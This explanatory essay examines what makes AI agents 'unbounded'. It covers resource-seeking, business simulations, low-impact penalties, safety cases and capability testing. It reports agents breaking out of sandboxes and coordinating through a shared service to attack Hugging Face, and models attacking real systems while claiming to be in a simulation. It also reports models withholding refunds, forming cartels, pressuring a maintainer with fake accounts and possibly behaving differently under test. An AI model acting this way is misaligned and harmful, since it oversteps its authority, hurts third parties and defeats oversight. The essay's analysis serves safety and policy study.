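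The assumption about "most" goals is harder to defend for trained models. The theorems count possible goals, but developers do not pick one at random. They train a model on particular examples and rewards, which make some goals far more likely than others. If training reliably produced an agent that ranked mixers first, the 18 orders in which something else comes first would be irrelevant. Training could also make resource-seeking more likely than the theorems suggest, for instance if developers rewarded an agent for profit. And a model that mostly imitates human writing may not choose by comparing outcomes. The theorems explain why resource-seeking would be unsurprising in a capable planner, but they do not give the probability that a particular trained model will seek resources.

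Philosophers disagree about how much the argument establishes, even for randomly chosen goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to show that rational agents with random desires would lean toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance. But it concludes that the odds of such an agent choosing to acquire resources are no better than even. Critics reply that these models include nothing like earning money now to spend it later, which is the behavior in dispute.

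### Agents that run simulated businesses

Current agents' ability to gain resources is easier to test than their tendency to seek them. Researchers have mainly tested this ability with simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine and found that they could manage each task but often lost coherence over a long run.

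Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. Its additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500, and its score is the average final balance over five runs. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. That is about 22 times the starting money, or growth of about 6% a week. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, or 9.7% a week, so the 10% in the shop example is not wildly high for a very small business.

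E-Commerce Bench simulates a more complicated year, in which an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four stores at once, while about a quarter of its suppliers turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,425 over five runs, about 14 times its starting money, although it ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some runs. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices when they reordered from the same honest suppliers.

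Running a simulated software company proved much harder. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents $1 million, 500 simulated days and a market with competitors and shifting demand. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above $1 million, even counting each model's best run out of three. A fixed-rule program with no language model beat them all. The ability to turn a little money into a lot evidently depends on the market as much as on the model, and newer models may do better in both markets.

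These results provide little evidence about instrumental convergence, because the instructions made money the goal. The agents' methods are more informative. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, so withholding refunds was not necessary to win. A model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently with real customers.

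### Computing power and copies

In these simulations, an agent can spend money on stock, advertising or research, but not on more computing power or another copy of itself. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, the limit stays at 4,000 turns however much money the agent has. Good results therefore don't show whether an agent could turn profit into more capacity to think and act.

Boddy and Joseph list self-replication among the harms that a misaligned agent could cause. The term covers two abilities. An agent built on a commercial model might start another session with the same provider, and the provider could shut down both. If the agent instead obtained the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and ran them elsewhere, the provider could not shut down that copy. An evaluation that counts both as "copying" would confuse a routine feature of software with a serious loss of control.

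The number of attempts matters too. Suppose replication takes four steps, including getting money and renting a computer, and an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It completes all four in about 41% of attempts. If attempts are independent and nobody intervenes after a failure, five attempts give it a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. A single test would make this agent look much less capable than it is.

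Copies also have to cover their own running costs if nobody else funds them. If a copy costs $200 a week to run and earns $220, it needs ten weeks to save enough for another copy's first week. If it costs $100 to run, it needs less than one week. Cheaper models could therefore spread faster even if they earned slightly less. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the difference in earnings might be small. In its simulated startups, which began with $200,000, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, but GLM-5 cost one-eleventh as much to run. Some laws set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, which does not measure its running costs or earnings.

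### Whose resources count

A conventional trading program might buy shares when their price falls below a 30-day average, sell when it recovers and reinvest the profit. If no one has limited how much it may hold, its resources are unbounded when measured by money alone. But it can buy only shares, so it cannot rent a computer or hire anyone. A definition based on accumulated money would wrongly include this program, and would treat the rule-based program in CEO-Bench as more worrying than every AI agent it beat. The shop's agent differs from these programs because it can convert money into other kinds of resource.

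The trading program can still do great financial damage. Suppose it borrows 1,000 shares and sells them for $10 each, expecting to buy them back for less. If the price rises to $50, it has to pay $50,000 to return shares it sold for $10,000. A share price has no maximum, so the possible loss has none either, even if the program's owner gave it only a few thousand dollars. None of the three $500 limits covers debts like this.

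It is unclear how to add up the resources of a company's fleet of agents. Suppose a retailer runs 200 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $500 a month. Together they can spend $100,000 a month, but that total matters only if they can use it for a common purpose. Mateusz distinguishes a model's properties from those of the larger system that contains it, and argues that the larger system determines the effects. That is right, but it does not settle where the larger system ends. Each agent has the whole company's resources if the system includes the retailer's bank account and staff, but no money at all if it includes only the software, since the money belongs to the retailer.

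A more useful rule would count all the resources an agent can commit, directly or through other agents, before a person has to make a real decision. If 200 purchasing agents can each spend $500, an agent that can direct the other 199 would count as having $100,000, while one that cannot influence the others would count as having $500. An employee who approves every request without reading it would not change either figure.

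This rule also applies across companies, because agents with different owners can act together. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which six agents run separate farms, roasters and retailers but can negotiate and trade with one another. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices. The same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding up resources by owner would count such a cartel as several small businesses, even though its members set prices together.

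## Unbounded actions and effects

A limit on money does not limit what an agent does with it, as the ten thousand false emails showed. To limit the agent's conduct, an owner could restrict the kinds of action it can take at each step, the sequences it can build from those actions, or the changes it causes in the world. Restricting the kinds of action is easiest, but it does not restrict the sequences or the changes.

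### From single actions to sequences

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take at each step. Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent has twenty possible actions, such as changing a price, placing an order or sending an email, and takes fifty steps a day. There are then 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences of actions for a single day. A computer checking a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶, so nobody can approve the agent by reviewing everything it might do.

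An agent can have a huge number of possible action sequences and still have bounded effects. The agent that can only adjust forty prices has an astronomical number of sequences, but none of them takes a $400 mixer below $360 or above $440, because the harness keeps each price within ten percent of what it was on the day of installation. If a programmer instead allows each change to be up to ten percent of the current price, each step still looks modest, but fifty cuts in a row bring the mixer down to $2.06. The original rule works because no single action can take a price outside the fixed range, so no sequence can either. Engineers call such a property an invariant, and a list of actions that each look harmless doesn't provide one.

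A short list of actions can also allow almost anything. If an agent's only action is "run this program", that action covers whatever its computer can do and, with internet access, much of what other computers will do on request. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company gave its research agents computers with tools such as a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software. The number of tools is a poor measure of what those agents could do.

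### What an agent may do and what it can do

An employee with a key to the till is allowed to take out change for customers, but is also able to empty it. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits what an agent is allowed to do by defining the agent's authority. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software can often limit what an AI agent is able to do. AI agents use many services through APIs, interfaces that define which requests one program accepts from another, and an API can block requests. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the way the law disciplines human agents.

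That is right for an agent that has to use the interface. An agent that can run its own code may find another route, and an API that accepts orders for pans will usually accept an order for a thousand pans that nobody wants. Common safeguards differ in what they supply:

| Safeguard | Limits what the agent is permitted to do | Limits what the agent is able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes | No |
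| Training to refuse harmful actions | No | No, but it makes those actions less likely |
| API that rejects certain requests | Not by itself | Yes, for actions that have to go through it |
| Approval of each payment | Yes | Yes, if somebody reads the requests and the agent has no other way to pay |
| Sandbox (a computer environment closed off from others) | Not by itself | Yes, unless it has a flaw or a wrong setting |
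| Monitoring | No | Only once somebody intervenes |

An agent can also do damage without exceeding either limit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent's job included setting prices and ordering stock, so a list of permitted kinds of action would have allowed nearly all of this.

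### Why effects are harder to limit

Suppose the shop's agent cuts the mixer's price from $400 to $360 in January. The harness can fully check the price change before it happens. The shop across the street matches the price, loses money on every mixer, lays off an assistant in April and closes in September. No check in January could have ruled out these effects, because they depended on decisions other people had not yet made.

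Even in September, it is hard to say how much of this the agent caused, because that requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened otherwise. If the other shop's sales fell by 30%, and a new supermarket would have reduced them by 20% anyway, the agent accounts for ten percentage points. But nobody can observe the town without the agent, so the 20% is an estimate, and if the estimate were 28%, the agent would account for only two points. The baseline also depends on what the owner would have done without the agent. If the owner would have made the same price cut by hand, the agent made no difference, although it took the action.

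A bound on an agent's effects would have to hold whatever the agent tries and however others respond. The harness with forty prices tightly limits what the shop can charge, but it doesn't guarantee that the shop's neighbor will stay in business.

### Measures of low impact

Some researchers have tried to make the agent itself count its effects. In the usual form, the agent maximizes

R − λD,

where R is its reward for the task, D measures how much it changes the world compared with a baseline, and λ sets how heavily change counts against it. This resembles the charge for effort in the $3,000 example, except that the agent pays for its effects.

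If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as the opening of a rival shop. A better baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, but this can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the shop the agent runs would have lost its lease in June without it. The agent earns the rent and collects its reward for profit, but then has a reason to let the lease lapse anyway, because the shop's survival counts as a change.

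Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind analyzed these incentives in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). They favored comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This gives the agent no incentive to undo its own good work, but also none to repair damage it did earlier. Unless D includes a forecast, the agent incurs no penalty in January for a closure in September.

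The choice of D matters as much as the baseline. Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which calculates D by adding up how much an action changes, up or down, the agent's ability to achieve each of several other goals it might have had. Suppose there are three such goals, and the agent could score 10, 8 and 5 on them if it did nothing now. A small discount on mixers changes these scores to 10.2, 8 and 5, so D is 0.2. A $50,000 loan changes them to 30, 25 and 40, so D is 20 + 17 + 35, or 72. If the loan adds 5 to the agent's reward for its real task, the agent declines it whenever λ is above 5/72, or about 0.07.

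This discourages an agent from gaining power, but somebody has to choose λ. If it is too low, the agent takes the loan, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. The measure also doesn't count harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. The ten thousand emails could ruin the neighbor while barely changing any of the three scores. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might also build a helper that gains power in its place. Turner and colleagues did reduce side effects in SafeLife, but that game, played on a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, is much simpler than a shop with customers and competitors.

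### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had finite tasks and were working in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A researcher from Redwood Research joined METR's team.

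OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data, from a target program. Its instructions allowed it to do this only by exploiting a particular flaw in that program. OpenAI ran every agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and meant to keep the agents apart. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards against hacking that its products have. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

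The weak point was an internal service that the agents shared for installing software. In May, agents in training had used it to leave each other notes, using the login OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw. Saving a file was ordinary, but many agents saving and reading files amounted to a message board. Other agents later exploited previously unknown flaws in the same service to reach the internet. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the sandboxed agents' access to a caching proxy, a go-between that stores copies of downloads, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some of its work required agents to install packages or browse, and that the service was meant to allow this without direct contact with the internet.

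Many agents looked for a way around their restrictions because their tasks could not be done as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the permitted method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. That fits the fact that more steps give an agent more chances to find a way around its restrictions.

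METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An AI classifier found this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they hesitated to submit it because they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting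 the flag. Much of the damage came from the same problem as in the $3,000 target example, because agents that could already finish kept working to make sure they would succeed.

The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. They also got around limits on individual agents. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A few left behind small programs that reported on the scoring after the agents had stopped.

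Cooperation on this scale weakens the protection that a set of barriers gives. Suppose, using made-up numbers for illustration, that a sandbox has three barriers and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past any one of them. If 20,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one gets past all three is about one in 50 million. If they share what they find, only one agent needs to find a way past each barrier. The chance of that is about 86% for each barrier and 65% for all three. This makes OpenAI's call for overlapping and independent controls harder to satisfy than it sounds.

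OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents but decided they did not need to stop the run. The agents' activity knocked out the shared service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8 an agent reached a public website. On July 20, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had already shut them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports on bills that followed.

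METR's investigation had serious limits. OpenAI defined the period it covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include why the safeguards failed or how the behavior arose in training. METR could not query the internal research model. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

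### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, and its longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. They also did not say which systems Claude was permitted to attack.

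The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public library used by Python programmers. How far the software spread depended on who installed it before the library removed it. The library removed it within an hour, but by then fifteen outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that these all belonged to security companies that scan new software, but one of them exposed login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

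Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company. It assumed that the attack was allowed because it could reach the company from the exercise network and because the company's name matched the fictional target's. It therefore treated access as evidence of permission. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns from that part of the transcript.

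In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view and identified two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as real.

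Anthropic also reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. At one of these points, when there were stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs. Adding a line that explicitly said the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

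For people who write rules for agents, the most useful result is that a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task lost much of its effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction that weakens this quickly falls short of a bound, and training has so far only reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

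Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a separate set of monitors, which checked reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these accidents with a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions there too, and an isolation failure can't explain them because the environment wasn't meant to be isolated.

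### Unbounded agents or failed bounds?

There is a good case for calling these agents bounded, with bounds that failed, rather than unbounded. Each had a task with an end, and the developers had tried to close off its environment. Specific faults explain how the agents got out, and Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. On this reading, the remedy is better isolation and faster shutdown.

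The opposing argument is that a barrier an agent can get through was never a bound. OpenAI's sandbox confined the agents that did not look for a way out. Anthropic's agents had no barrier to break, because the connection was open from the start and the developers wrongly believed there was a limit. Factors largely outside the sandbox's design finally stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended suddenly on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

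The first reading is more accurate about the agents' assigned goals, and the second about their actions and effects. But OpenAI's agents don't fit neatly even into that division, because some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, without any instruction to do so. Each agent seems to have stayed within its budget, but the work moved to agents with more budget left.

When a regulator can act depends on which reading it adopts. A ban on agents that are unbounded by design would not have applied to OpenAI's agents when testing resumed on July 7. If the regulator instead considered what the agents could do, they were already unbounded, but nobody had shown that the rebuilt service would let them reach the internet. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that developers can know in advance what their systems can do, because it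 treats AI systems as "meaningfully bounded at deployment". If an inspector had asked on July 7 whether the agents could reach the internet, the engineers, who had just repaired the service, might well have said no in good faith.

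## Unbounded as having no known upper limit

OpenAI's engineers had no evidence strong enough to justify confidence in the rebuilt service. Policy writers often mean a similar lack of evidence when they call an AI system unbounded. Mateusz defined unbounded AI as AI without a justified upper limit low enough to exclude catastrophe. Because this definition depends on the available evidence, a system can become bounded or unbounded without changing.

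### A property of the evidence

Suppose that a single number could measure a system's ability, and that a catastrophe becomes possible at 70. The kitchenware shop's agent can never exceed 20, but nobody has studied it, and the evidence leaves open anything up to 90, so it counts as unbounded. If researchers then learn to read its internal workings and show that it cannot exceed 40, it becomes bounded, although the agent itself has not changed. A different system that can reach 65 is also bounded if somebody has shown that it stays below 68. The shop's agent was less capable than this system even while it counted as unbounded.

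Better knowledge can also remove a limit. If somebody finds a prompting method that gets much more out of the agent, the evidence for the old limit no longer holds. Mateusz points out that a model may also gain abilities when a developer puts it into an agent's scaffold, and lose some when people monitor its reasoning. The danger level itself could fall from 70 to 50 if, say, a new mail-order laboratory offered to make any molecule for anyone. A justified limit therefore applies only to a particular setup at a particular time.

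This definition gives developers a reason to investigate their systems' limits. If a law covered only systems known to be dangerous, a developer could avoid it by not testing. Under Mateusz's definition, an untested system is unbounded unless there is other evidence of its limits. The definition doesn't settle who must find that evidence convincing, and a developer may have test results that nobody outside the company has seen.

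### The condition in A Narrow Path

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people across a general range of tasks, for at least 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists its four safety conditions:

- no AIs improving AIs;
- no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment;
- no unbounded AIs;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that AI systems cannot reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

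Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained the third condition in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it, but AI developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and they may still be discovering new abilities a year after testing. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, suggest that a larger model will be more capable, but not at what point it will start to persuade people or write code as well as a professional.

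Miotti argues that the other conditions depend on this one. A developer who doesn't know what a system can do has little basis for promising that it won't break out of its environment.

Some systems easily meet the condition. Miotti's example is a program that scans medical images for cancer. It was trained only on such images, outputs only text, and is not connected to anything that can run code, so its developer can be confident that it will not hack other computers. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is far more powerful, but Miotti considers it bounded too, while granting that complete certainty is always hard.

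The condition is also narrower than its name suggests. Developers would have to show that a system lacks particular dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping somebody develop a biological weapon, rather than put a ceiling on everything it can do. Miotti would put the burden of proof on developers but let them choose the method. This makes the task more manageable, provided the list of dangerous abilities is complete.

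### Effects inside and outside a domain

Mateusz's essay turns the idea into a scheme for judging a whole system, including the software and people around the model. The assessor first names the domain in which the system is meant to work. The assessor then asks how large the system's effects could become and whether people could interrupt them in time, answering both questions separately for effects inside and outside that domain. A system is bounded if the four answers together are enough to conclude that using it won't cause unacceptable damage.

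One of the essay's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the scientific literature for possible drugs, then designs and runs experiments on cells or organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs). With a few details added, the four answers might be:

| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside drug research** | An experiment could damage equipment or produce a dangerous compound. An outside check of every experiment and a limit on quantities would keep the damage small. | Staff can stop a reaction. They cannot undo harm that appears years after patients start taking a drug. |
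| **Outside drug research** | The assistant could do great damage if it were able to manipulate people or copy itself to other computers. | Staff can unplug the laboratory's computers, but not a copy running elsewhere. |

The answers outside the domain cause the most trouble. Mateusz wants stronger limits there because people have less control over the outside world, and he would deny the assistant the skills to persuade people or copy itself. But the assistant needs the internet to search the literature. A laboratory could give it a stored copy instead, which would remove one route to the outside world but leave out the newest papers.

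Under the scheme, interruptibility can make up for some uncertainty about effects. The larger the possible effects, or the less anyone knows about them, the surer people need to be that they can stop the system. This works only if people notice the effects before they become unacceptable. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 12 days after one of them first reached a public website. The slow-acting drug is a harder case, because there may be nothing to notice until it is too late. Mateusz would therefore require thorough trials on animals and people before anyone relies on the assistant's results.

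The assessor must also understand the domain well enough to answer all four questions. Mateusz therefore rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, though it might handle subtasks that people can check.

### What could justify an upper limit

The justification for the cancer scanner comes from how the system is built. For a general model with access to tools, developers usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes doing this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer says which outcomes would be unacceptable, divides the system into parts, and argues first that no part will cause such an outcome, then that interactions between the parts won't either. A chart shows which claims support which others, and the developer can attach a probability to each claim.

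A safety case can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one. The first argument puts an upper limit on what the model can do. The second puts one on what the larger system of model and controls can do, if the controls hold. The third limits neither, because a model that can be trusted not to cause a catastrophe may still be able to cause one.

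Most of the evidence about general models comes from tests, but a clean test record proves little. Suppose testers give an agent 300 chances to do something harmful and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that is about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, they would need about three million clean trials.

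Even the 1% figure holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the agent behaves well in 270 of the 300 trials because it recognizes them as tests. Only the other 30 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the 95% limit rises to 9.5%, or 95,000 failures in a million. The testers wouldn't know this, because the record would still show 300 trials without a failure.

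The calculation also concerns how often an agent does something, not whether it can. Although one success proves an ability, an agent that has failed a thousand times might still succeed for another tester with a better prompt, more time or a larger budget. Justifying an upper limit from test results therefore requires some further reason to think that other conditions would not change them much.

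### How quickly limits found by testing expire

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for the models to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

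The Institute then built something much harder. Its range Zero Energy follows many of the best practices for defending a network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run:

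| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. The Institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first two conditions matter less for an upper limit, because a limit that depends on safeguards fails if somebody removes them. The head start matters more, because the model might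 have done worse without it.

Zero Energy can still help to set an upper limit on the ability of a model that fails it, but for GPT-6.2 Astra it now provides only a lower limit. Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95% confidence that the model would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time, but they don't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it. The Institute needs a new range to find that out, and building the last one took more time than was needed to beat it.

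Other tests still include tasks that the models fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the security company Irregular tried the model on 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty, it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". That is evidence of a limit for these two models, but it would be a poor basis for predicting their successors' performance, given what happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

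OpenAI had already described a missing limit in almost the same terms as Mateusz. Its safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level because early evaluation results were so strong. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the Institute's results support that decision.

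### Agents that recognize a test

In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The Institute later simulated the situation with several models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters for setting a limit, because only an improvement from training would carry over to real use.

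Newer models do not always show more awareness of being tested. In an earlier study of four models, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both could tell tests from real use when asked, so a model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it.

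A model's statement that it is in a test can also be an excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behavior. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

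The AI Security Institute has also acknowledged that a sophisticated model might sabotage its developers' work only when confident of success, and that the Institute's methods might not catch this. Such a model could pass every test without recognizing any of them as tests, because none offered a good enough opportunity for sabotage.

### Whether anyone can prove a limit

A mathematical proof might establish a ceiling where tests cannot, but *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no general method of proof could exist. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input.

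No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it would ever harm people. If such a checker existed, it could also determine whether any harmless calculation ever finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs the calculation and, if it finishes, does something harmful. This program would cause harm only if the calculation finished, so checking it for harm would reveal whether the calculation finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every calculation, whether it finishes.

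The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but people can still prove many particular programs safe. Showing that a program that counts to a thousand will stop doesn't require solving the halting problem. Neither does proving that the harness with forty prices keeps each price within its range, whatever model is connected to it.

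A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It might approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. If its proofs are correct, it never approves a harmful program, but Turing's result means that it will reject some harmless ones. A ban on AI systems without a justified limit works in much the same way, so some harmless systems would fail even if the inspectors made no mistakes.

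Developers can reduce that burden by designing systems so that a proof is possible. Mateusz quotes the proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. Other people can then check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it.

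The proof is only as reliable as the world model. A few lines of arithmetic describe the forty prices completely, but proving that the agent will not drive the shop across the street out of business would require a model of the whole town, including how its shopkeepers respond to a price cut. In one ambitious version of the proposal, advanced AI systems would help build the world model. Mateusz notes that those systems could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose, which is why the plan calls for a model written in a language that people can read and software can check.

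### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the notion covers every general model, since nobody can list everything one might do. Miotti replies that general systems can be bounded in principle, though perhaps not once they far exceed human ability, and that "it just hasn't been done". To bound a model's ability in chemistry, for example, a developer might show that its training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from the other data. That would be hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet, and it would not be enough for one that can look chemistry up.

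This reply is a considerable concession, because for now the condition would exclude the most capable general models, which is close to what ControlAI wants. But it need not exclude every general model. If millions of people have used an old, weak chatbot for years and tried hard to misuse it, their failures are decent evidence of a limit, at least until somebody gives it new tools.

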